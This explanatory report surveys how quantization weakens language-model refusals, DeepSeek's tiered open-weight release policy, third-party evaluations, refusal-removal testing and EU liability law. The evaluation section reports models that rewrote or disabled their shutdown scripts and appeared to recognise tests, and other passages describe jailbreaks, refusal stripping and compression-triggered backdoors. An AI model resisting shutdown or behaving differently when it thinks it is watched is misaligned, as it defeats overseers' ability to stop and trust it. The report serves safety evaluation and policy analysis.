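Medical tests show a similar pattern. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one set of exam questions better than any other model after 4-bit compression. But its refusal rate on a medical safety test also fell the most, by 17.8%.

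### A larger study with milder results

Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion, also in June, in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and had a panel of six models judge about 322,000 responses. For seven of the nine models, 4-bit compression left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it. The clear damage was concentrated in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before compression and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

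Prasad and Pal found a larger risk in the sampling temperature, which sets how often the software picks a word fragment other than the most likely one. At 0, it always picks the most likely. Raising the temperature often changed the average attack success rate only modestly, but it made vulnerable models inconsistent. The study's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of changed decisions rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.

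Inconsistent refusals help a user who is willing to ask again. If the model refuses a request nine times out of ten, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. A safety test that samples each request once would miss this.

Compression and high temperature did not make each other systematically worse. Their combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

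### Size and narrow margins

Model size could explain part of the disagreement. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal rates by 62 to 68 points for the 1-billion-weight Llama, 21 to 23 points for the 3-billion-weight version and 12 to 16 points for Mistral-7B. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that compression raised attack success on a 7-billion-weight model by 4.4 and 3.0 points in two tests, but slightly lowered it on a 13-billion-weight model. These results cover only a few models, which also differ in ways other than size.

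The baseline matters too, because rounding mainly changes decisions that were close already. Let $m$ be a decision's margin, its distance from the point where the model would decide the other way. If compression adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(\text{decision changes}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a bell curve below a given value. A refusal with a margin of $3\sigma$ has a 0.1% chance of turning into an answer, and one with a margin of $0.5\sigma$ has a 31% chance. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on compressed reward models, which score other models' answers. In all 30 combinations of model and format, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had margins below $2\sigma$.

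Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error, so going from 8 bits to 4 makes $\sigma$ about 16 times as large. A refusal with a margin of $8\sigma$ at 8 bits is practically certain to survive, but at 4 bits the same margin is only $0.5\sigma$.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why compression tends to worsen a model's existing faults. In its tests of AI agents, Gemma-4 sometimes called tools that did not exist, and compression made it do so more often. A model that fails often probably has many close decisions, so SmolLM3-3B's large loss fits the pattern.

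*QuantiBias* (2026) found that refusals survived compression while bias in open-ended answers got worse. The paper suggests that safety training directly reinforces refusals of openly harmful requests, which gives them wide margins. A compressed model could therefore pass a test of these refusals even if its other behaviour has deteriorated.

But a high refusal rate does not guarantee wide margins. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 68 points, so the model must have refused at least 68% of the requests before compression. The original rate did not show how fragile most of those refusals were.

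### Why two copies in the same format can differ

Both June studies used AWQ at 4 bits, so the format alone can't explain the disagreement. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) offers a better explanation, which is that each compressed copy has its own pattern of rounding errors, and that pattern determines whether the copy refuses more or less.

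Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights in a standard 4-bit format. Compression changed two of them, in opposite directions. When the test software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the compressed Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The compressed Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, fulfilling 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

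To test whether any error of this size would do the same, Kaya made copies with fake rounding errors, using either the real errors in shuffled order or random noise of equal size. Individual fakes shifted Llama's behaviour by up to about 7 points in either direction, but the average over six fakes was close to zero for both models. Scaling the real error up or down changed the behaviour almost in proportion. With half the real error, Llama fulfilled jailbreak prompts 5.8 points less often, although its ability to predict ordinary text had barely changed.

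The results for Llama-3.2-3B show how far apart two tests of the same model and format can be:

| Format | Kadadekar: change in refusals of harmful requests | Kaya: change in jailbreak prompts fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −22.7 points | +1.0 points |
| GPTQ | −20.9 points | −5.2 points |

The GPTQ copy had become less safe by Kadadekar's test but more cautious by Kaya's. The tests used different requests, and AWQ and GPTQ copies also depend on the software and sample texts used to make them. The two studies agree better on Q4_K_M, a popular GGUF format. It changed judged refusals by no more than 2.7 points in Kadadekar's tests and had no significant effect on either of the two models Kaya tested it on.

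Kaya's experiments covered only small models, but they suggest that a result for "AWQ" or "4-bit" applies only to the files tested. Both June studies can therefore be right about their own copies. Anyone who publishes or installs a compressed copy has to compare that file with its original.

### How scoring changes the result

The same answers can yield very different refusal rates depending on how refusals are counted. In Kadadekar's tests, counting by stock refusal phrases and counting with a judge model gave rates up to 65 percentage points apart for a single copy of a model. Phrase matching can miscount because a model may apologise and then help anyway, or decline without using a stock phrase.

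Kaya measured a 6.2-point increase in harmful continuations by Qwen2.5-3B using a judge model, and a 19.4-point increase using human labels. The test cut answers off after 128 tokens, and Kaya labelled an answer harmful once it had clearly begun to help, even if the harmful details were still missing. Kaya was the only human labeller, and the uncertainty range is 6 to 33 points, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

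A broken model can also look safe, as a model trained with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) did in TamperTest. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested Gemma-7B in several formats on harmful prompts. AWQ and GPTQ changed its share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. With SmoothQuant, which also compresses activations, the model gave no unsafe answers, but 99.8% of its answers were invalid.

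Even harmless compression changes some individual answers. Kaya's 8-bit copies got a different label from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went both ways and the overall rate stayed about the same. So if a copy answers a few prompts that the original refused, that is only weak evidence of damage.

### Refusals lost through the cache

Compressing only the KV cache can be just as damaging. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. They took the harmful requests each model had originally refused and counted how many it answered after its cache was compressed.

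Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was only 1.03 times the original, so an operator who monitored perplexity alone would have missed the loss. The operator would have noticed the damage to Qwen-2.5-7B, whose perplexity rose about 1,800-fold with a 6-bit cache.

Xu and colleagues found no number of bits that was safe for every model. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals with a 3-bit cache and lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits. Larger models often tolerated lower precision, but they could still lose their refusals. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, was safe at 4 bits, while the 72-billion-weight Qwen lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits. At such low precision, some models also refused harmless requests. Yi-9B's rate of needless refusals rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

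How many refusals a model loses also depends on which 8-bit format its cache uses. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit format and 7.1% with another. It lost 0.2% with a simulated cache that used 256 evenly spaced values. The most damaging format uses most of its bits to cover a wide range of values, which leaves few for precision. Cache compression is common enough for this to matter. Xu and colleagues describe it as a production default in vLLM and two similar programs.

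The damage depends on which activations share a rounding scale. In the earlier example, a single weight of 7 erased its small neighbours, and a cache has a similar problem if the numbers that matter for refusal are small and share a scale with a few very large ones. Perplexity can stay steady even then, because it reflects the whole representation, while refusal depends on a small part of it.

To see whether a finer scale would help, Xu and colleagues compressed the most sensitive layer of each model in two ways, once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel (each position in the stored lists of numbers). They then calculated

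$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{refusals lost with a shared scale}}$$

Using a separate scale for each channel prevented all the losses in that layer for Gemma-2-9B, a per-channel reduction (PCR) of 100%. For Qwen-2.5-7B the PCR was 54.5%, which suggests that some of the numbers behind its refusals are among the large ones.

The team used this measure and the number of sensitive layers to choose a repair for each model. For some models, they used a separate scale for every 64 channels, and for others they kept the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

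| Model | Bits in the cache | Repair | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Scale per 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% | about 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | Scale per 64 channels | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
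| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Scale per 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% | about 3% |

Choosing the wrong repair can leave a model almost unprotected. Qwen still lost 88.2% of its refusals when it was repaired with finer scales instead of two protected layers. The diagnosis takes a host only about 35 minutes on one data-centre chip and needs no retraining. But Mistral still lost 7.3% of its refusals after the repair, and Phi's repair used up much of the memory that compression had saved.

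*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) attributes these differences to how developers train models after pretraining, not to the models' architecture. Some training methods apparently concentrate refusal in a few places, while others spread it out. If so, a new version of a model could need a different cache setting even if its architecture stays the same.

### Keeping refusals through compression

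The simplest way to protect refusals is to compress the weights less. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change in its overall rate after correction for multiple tests, and the clinical study broadly recommends 8-bit GPTQ. But an 8-bit copy needs nearly twice the memory of a 4-bit one, which rules it out on many phones and laptops.

Other methods change how the software compresses the model. *Q-realign* (2026), meant for models that have lost refusals through fine-tuning, adjusts the rounding in each layer until harmful and harmless requests again produce clearly different activations. It restored the safety of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights in 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. This would suit a business like the bank in the previous section, which may want to compress its fine-tuned model anyway.

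*Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) compresses only the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. Coarse rounding discards part of what fine-tuning changed, which can include damage to the refusals. In tests on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 and 13 billion weights, the method made the models more resistant to fine-tuning that breaks their safety, but somewhat reduced their performance. It helps a host that keeps one original model and many customer versions, but it cannot shrink the original.

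A host can also store the weights most important to safety at higher precision, the idea behind Critical Weight Protection. Le (2026) explores a similar mix of precisions in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*. For compressed models fine-tuned with LoRA, Le also proposes moving the added weights back towards directions associated with safe behaviour.

Developers could instead prepare a model for compression during safety training. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) describes training meant to make refusals withstand small changes to the weights from rounding, random noise or hardware faults. This resembles the way TAR trains models against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but it should be easier because ordinary rounding isn't chosen to exploit a model's weak points.

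The results for these repairs come from the teams that developed them, so a host should still test the finished compressed copy. Testing only the original would also miss the kind of sabotage that Egashira, Staab and colleagues demonstrate in *Mind the Gap*, in which someone prepares a model to misbehave only after it is compressed.

### Classifiers in front of a compressed model

Compressing the main model leaves a separate text classifier unchanged, but a developer may want to compress the classifier too, to save memory on a phone.

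Meta quantized its safety classifier Llama Guard 3-1B. According to *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), the compressed version takes up about 440 megabytes, a seventh of the original size. It was more accurate than the original in English and five of eight other languages, with fewer false alarms. Meta had also removed parts of the network and retrained the classifier on the outputs of a larger one, so these results are not evidence that rounding alone is harmless.

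Overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual decisions change. *The Vulnerability Window* also tested chat models that judged pairs of answers. Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits reversed 6.4% of its decisions but changed its accuracy by only 0.07 points, because 96 decisions went from wrong to right and 94 from right to wrong. A safety classifier that changed in this way would block about as many harmful requests as before, but not exactly the same ones. Its operator would need to retest any jailbreak that the classifier had been trained to stop.

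### Probes and steering in a compressed model

Probes survive compression much better than they survive fine-tuning. In Duan's 840 tests of unchanged probes on compressed models, only 1.9% showed a large drop in accuracy, and none of the probes became unusable. Fine-tuning a model that was already compressed did the most damage, with large drops in 54% of tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning lowered the AUC of probes on Qwen2.5-3B by roughly 8 to 10 points, and that compression caused no comparable drop.

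Quantization also has little effect on the activations that probes read. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measures how strongly concepts such as harmful content stand out in a model's activations. These measurements changed by at most 4.4% across 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The method still flagged a model for missing safety training when that model was quantized to 4 bits.

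Kadadekar found that quantization also left the refusal direction nearly unchanged, even in copies that had stopped refusing. In every AWQ and GPTQ copy examined, its cosine similarity to the original direction was above 0.97, a rotation of less than about 14 degrees. A model can evidently stop refusing while still representing harm much as before, as Guo and colleagues observed after harmless fine-tuning. Refusals therefore need to be tested directly, because an intact refusal direction doesn't show that the model still refuses. A probe may still catch requests that the compressed model no longer refuses.

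Steering directions are similarly stable. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) calculated directions for sentiment and answer length separately at each precision, in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The 8-bit directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 to the originals, and the 4-bit ones at least 0.945. Steering towards a given sentiment took between 0.74 and 1.12 times the original strength, with no consistent trend. Compressing Mistral-7B did more harm than steering it. Compression to 4 bits alone cut its score in school mathematics from 54.5% to 36.5%.

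Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested whether an operator can keep using steering fitted to the original model after compressing it. The steering was designed to reduce toxic language in two models with about 2 billion weights. At high strength, it removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity in the compressed models. In a 4-bit model, toxicity was not significantly higher with the original fit than with refitted steering.

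Neither steering study measured refusals, and Bhandari and Wade had dropped refusal from their planned tests. The stable directions are a good reason to expect refusal steering to keep working, but its effect also depends on how close each request is to the point where the model refuses. Compression can shift that point even when the direction hardly changes, so an operator would have to test the steering strength used before compression on both harmful and harmless requests.

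## DeepSeek's release rule and testing without filters

The Chinese company DeepSeek has so far regularly published its models. In an earlier account of how it trains them, it wrote that it released "all model weights" under the permissive MIT licence, which Z.ai also chose for GLM-5.3. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that ends this automatic release. It may now offer a model on its own servers without releasing the weights. If it plans to publish a model, it will also test that model without the hosted version's filters, because the download does not include them.

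### Two approvals and three tiers

DeepSeek distributes its models through its website, through its API and as downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each route now needs its own approval, so a model approved for the website is not automatically approved for download.

The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then assigns a tier.

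| Tier | Level in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

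A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its risk categories from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng Qian, 2026) gives the fullest account of how DeepSeek reaches a release decision. DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available for the chosen release route reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For each kind of harm, the assessors record its severity and likelihood, their uncertainty, and the release's marginal and cumulative contribution to the risk. At L2, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release. This favours protection in the weights, such as filtering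 the training data, over filters on a server.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. They come from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

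### An imagined model in the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scored it from 0 to 100 in each area. All the numbers here are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 90 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 58 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 82 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 75 | L1 |

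The new model averages 61 and the best open-weight scores average 62, so an overall ranking would have put it in L1. Ranking each area separately shows that the model is unusually good at manipulating people. That result alone determines whether the weights can be released, because DeepSeek cannot publish the model without also publishing this ability.

DeepSeek could still approve the model for its website, where it can use filters to block manipulative uses and tighten them later. To publish the weights, it would have to test the model without those filters and show that the remaining risk of manipulation stays clear of the red line. If it could show this, the committee would decide whether to publish. If not, DeepSeek could keep the model on its servers, or train a less manipulative version and start again.

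Suppose DeepSeek waits six months, and in that time another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 75 for cyberattacks and 85 for manipulation. The unchanged DeepSeek model is now in L1 in all four areas, so it needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval.

### Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro

About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the version of DeepSeek's main open-weight model released on 13 August. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation. According to the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia is not fully independent, however, because DeepSeek's red lines draw on a framework that Concordia helped write.

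Concordia ran 36 evaluations: 16 of capability, 13 of the model's tendencies and 7 of its resistance to attack (Le Monde Informatique, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). It tested the model through an API, with and without filters, and compared the results with those of V4 Pro's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most widely reported result is about shutdown. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the model worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once its task was done. V4 Pro rewrote or disabled the script in 40% of the relevant cases without filters and 12% with them. In one of the cases without filters, it made the script print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

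The difference matters for the release rule because someone who downloads V4 Pro gets the model without DeepSeek's filters. Still, neither percentage is a forecast of everyday behaviour. Faisal reports that the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 80% of the unfiltered runs, and it might act differently when it does not suspect a test. Concordia's summary also does not give the number of cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

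A second Chinese group found a similar rate in another DeepSeek model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, which took no money from DeepSeek, tested V4.1 Flash through the public API. When the model learned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests.

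Fangcun's result suggests an easy precaution, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can add such an instruction to the system prompt. Most operators would have good reason to add it, since they want to be able to stop their own software.

A user planning harm has no such reason to keep a model's refusals working, so Concordia's jailbreak results are more worrying. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Filters improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that the US research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

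DeepSeek could probably have published V4 Pro easily under the new rule. Concordia found its dangerous capabilities weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek's own tests showed the same, the model would be rated L1 in every area. The shutdown and jailbreak results would then count only in the standard safety assessment, and the ethics committee would not have to approve the release. But Concordia warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk".

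### Filters off, refusals still in place

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the required test as one without "service-level safeguards". This is clearly better than testing only the hosted product, because it shows what happens when somebody downloads the official copy and runs it unmodified.

But a downloader can remove trained-in refusals as well as filters, and altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release. Testing a model with its refusals in place gives little information about those copies. Two earlier projects went beyond such tests. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss model adversarially before releasing it in August 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that FAR.AI published in July 2025 for testing models before and after someone removes their refusals.

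| State of the model in the test | Whose situation it resembles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on, refusals intact | A customer of the hosted service | Concordia AI's filtered runs |
| Filters off, refusals intact | Someone running the official download | DeepSeek's release test |
| Filters off, refusals removed | Someone running an altered copy | The toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Refusals removed, dangerous skills trained further | A well-equipped attacker | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss |

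Testing a model with its refusals in place can put it in the wrong tier. Capability tests often include tasks that look harmful, and a model gets no credit for a task it refuses, even if it could do it. If the imagined model refuses a quarter of the cyber tasks, regardless of their difficulty, its score falls from 72 to 54. That is below the best open-weight score of 65, so the model moves from L2 to L1. Better refusal training would therefore make the weights easier to publish, even though an attacker could strip the refusals and recover the full 72.

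Concordia checked its logs for refusals of this kind. A developer can avoid the problem altogether by measuring capability on a copy of the model that no longer refuses.

### Measuring what refusals hide

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Their toolkit removes refusals either by fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, which the team supplies, or by editing the weights to suppress the refusal direction.

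The toolkit then measures two things separately. Accuracy $a$ is the share of correct answers on a test of hazardous knowledge, such as the biology questions in WMDP. Compliance $c$ is the rate at which the model goes along with openly dangerous requests. The team wrote 283 such requests on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks, with the help of another model. The product of the two measures estimates how much dangerous help a user could get, and the gap is

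$$\text{safety gap} = a_1c_1 - a_0c_0$$

where 0 stands for the original model and 1 for the altered one. An invented example shows why both halves are needed. It assumes that removing the refusals leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Estimated dangerous help, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 10% | 95% | 0.04 → 0.38 | 0.34 |
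| Large | 80% | 5% | 95% | 0.04 → 0.76 | 0.72 |

The two models look equally safe while their refusals are in place, but once those are removed, the large one gives twice as much dangerous help because it has twice as much knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in tests of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, where the safety gap grew with model size.

The measure can also show whether a model lacks knowledge or only withholds it. If a developer had successfully filtered the training data, the model would score low on accuracy, so an attacker would gain less by removing its refusals. This would suit DeepSeek, which, according to Cheng, screens its pretraining data and prefers safeguards that last.

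The measure is rough, however. A model that knows nothing would still get 25% of the WMDP questions right by guessing, and with the large model's compliance rates it would have a safety gap of about 0.23. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert-checked answers, but they knew of no such collection and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

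OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were more demanding. Its researchers removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave the model web access and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. Gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

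This approach comes closest to measuring what a developer needs to know before publishing weights: how dangerous skilled attackers could make the model. But the result is only as good as the developer's own attempt to make the model dangerous, and attackers can keep improving their training methods and the tools around the model for years.

The simpler test costs little for a company that trains leading models. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400. DeepSeek could reasonably do the same with every model it plans to publish and save the more expensive adversarial training for L2 and L3.

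### A standard that moves with competitors

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have already released. The reasoning is that if attackers can already download a more dangerous model, they gain little from a weaker one, and withholding it would mainly hurt legitimate users.

A model that scores lower on capability tests can still add to the danger if it is cheaper to run, because many more people may be able to use it for attacks. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, is weaker than the full GLM-5.3 but cheaper to run. DeepSeek's assessors record cumulative as well as marginal contributions to risk, which could catch such cases if they give the cumulative contributions enough weight.

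The bigger problem is that the L3 threshold rises as closed models improve. An open-weight model that DeepSeek would withhold this year may therefore need only L2 approval next year, even if hospitals and power companies are no better protected. If several developers used the same rule, one risky release would make it easier for the others to publish models just below it.

How DeepSeek scores the closed models also matters. Because of its classifiers, Fable 5 would look far weaker than Mythos 5 in a test of hacking skills through the public API. DeepSeek's own models would move from L2 to L3 sooner if it compared them with such a score than if it used published results for Mythos 5.

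### Judgement behind closed doors

ChinaTechNews points to two other weaknesses. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models.

Judging each release has some advantages over setting a fixed score limit. Fixed limits go out of date as models master the tests, and a developer may be tempted to train its models to meet them. The shutdown tests also show how hard it would be to choose a limit. A limit of 20% would have rejected V4 Pro without filters and accepted it with them, and in most of the unfiltered runs the model apparently detected that it was being tested.

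Without a number, outsiders need to see DeepSeek's reasoning, but they will see only part of it. DeepSeek promises that each model card, the document that accompanies a release, will list the risk areas it assessed, summarise the results and explain why it decided to publish. That is useful, but readers can't check a margin from a summary. DeepSeek may have good reasons to keep some details private, since an account of how close a model comes to helping with a weapon could help an attacker. It could still show the full analysis to an outside tester, and it has already hired one to evaluate V4 Pro.

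DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases, but the committee that makes the final decision consists mainly of DeepSeek staff, including some from the product team. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that AI companies will always keep voluntary safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests. The committee will probably face its first serious test when DeepSeek has an L3 model that its competitors would like to match.

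### The case for the policy

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, let organisations keep their data on their own machines and allow outsiders to inspect a model. Defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems, and they depend less on any single provider. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June supports this last point, since a downloaded model would have kept running.

DeepSeek's rule withholds its most capable models by default and puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish them, though a company with its views could have kept publishing everything. Judging each risk area separately makes it harder for a good average to hide one dangerous ability. By testing without filters, DeepSeek also acknowledges that the hosted product and the download are different products, even though they share the same weights.

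The policy is also a large change from DeepSeek's earlier practice. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for its reasoning model R1 or for its other models.

### What other developers do

Dombrowski and colleagues found that other publishers of open weights also disclosed little. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba published a short evaluation of Qwen2.5, in which the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. As far as the team knew, neither company had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

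Outside testing has since become more common in China. Stan reports that Tencent had two safety companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. Under DeepSeek's rule, GLM-5.3 would probably have been at least L2 for cyberattacks, because CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model in that area. Z.ai would then have needed a red-line analysis and a committee's approval, though its two-week delay might have been long enough for both.

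OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed but has published the weights of weaker ones, such as gpt-oss. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. Liu reports that OpenAI also paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a speed limit on using AI to develop more capable AI.

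DeepSeek could also delay training, but its new policy applies mainly once a model exists. After a release, DeepSeek plans to follow research and news reports about the model and to accept complaints through a public contact address. If the weights are public, it can use what it learns only to improve the next model.

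## Liability in the European Union when a safeguard is gone

DeepSeek's release policy is voluntary and provides no compensation to people harmed by a published model. In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, and products now include software. The AI Act puts duties on companies that supply AI models. The European Commission can fine them for breaches, but the fines do not go to victims.

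The new Directive's rules only start to apply on 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied them to a model that lost its safeguards. For now, how they would apply to such a model has to be worked out from the text, which is ambiguous on several points.

### The two laws in December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives the 27 member states until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put it into effect. Its original text covers products that reach the market after that day. A later correction changed this to products marketed after 8 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

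By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the Directive into national law. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot invoke the Directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

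Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. GLM-5.3, published in August, therefore starts out under the old rules. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so an altered copy that a company puts on the market in 2027 could come under the new rules.

The AI Act is a regulation, so it needs no national laws to take effect. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

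Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), delayed a different part of the Act. It postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade association.

Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and how they had changed their safety practices in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow such requests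 with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

### Software as a product

Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. To hold the maker liable, an injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was at fault.

Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination, breaches of privacy, or damage to property and data used for business. A company whose files are encrypted by ransomware made with a copy of GLM-5.3 whose safeguards had been removed would have no claim under the Directive and would have to rely on other laws. The same is true of a loan applicant whom a bank's fine-tuned model rejected because of her sex.

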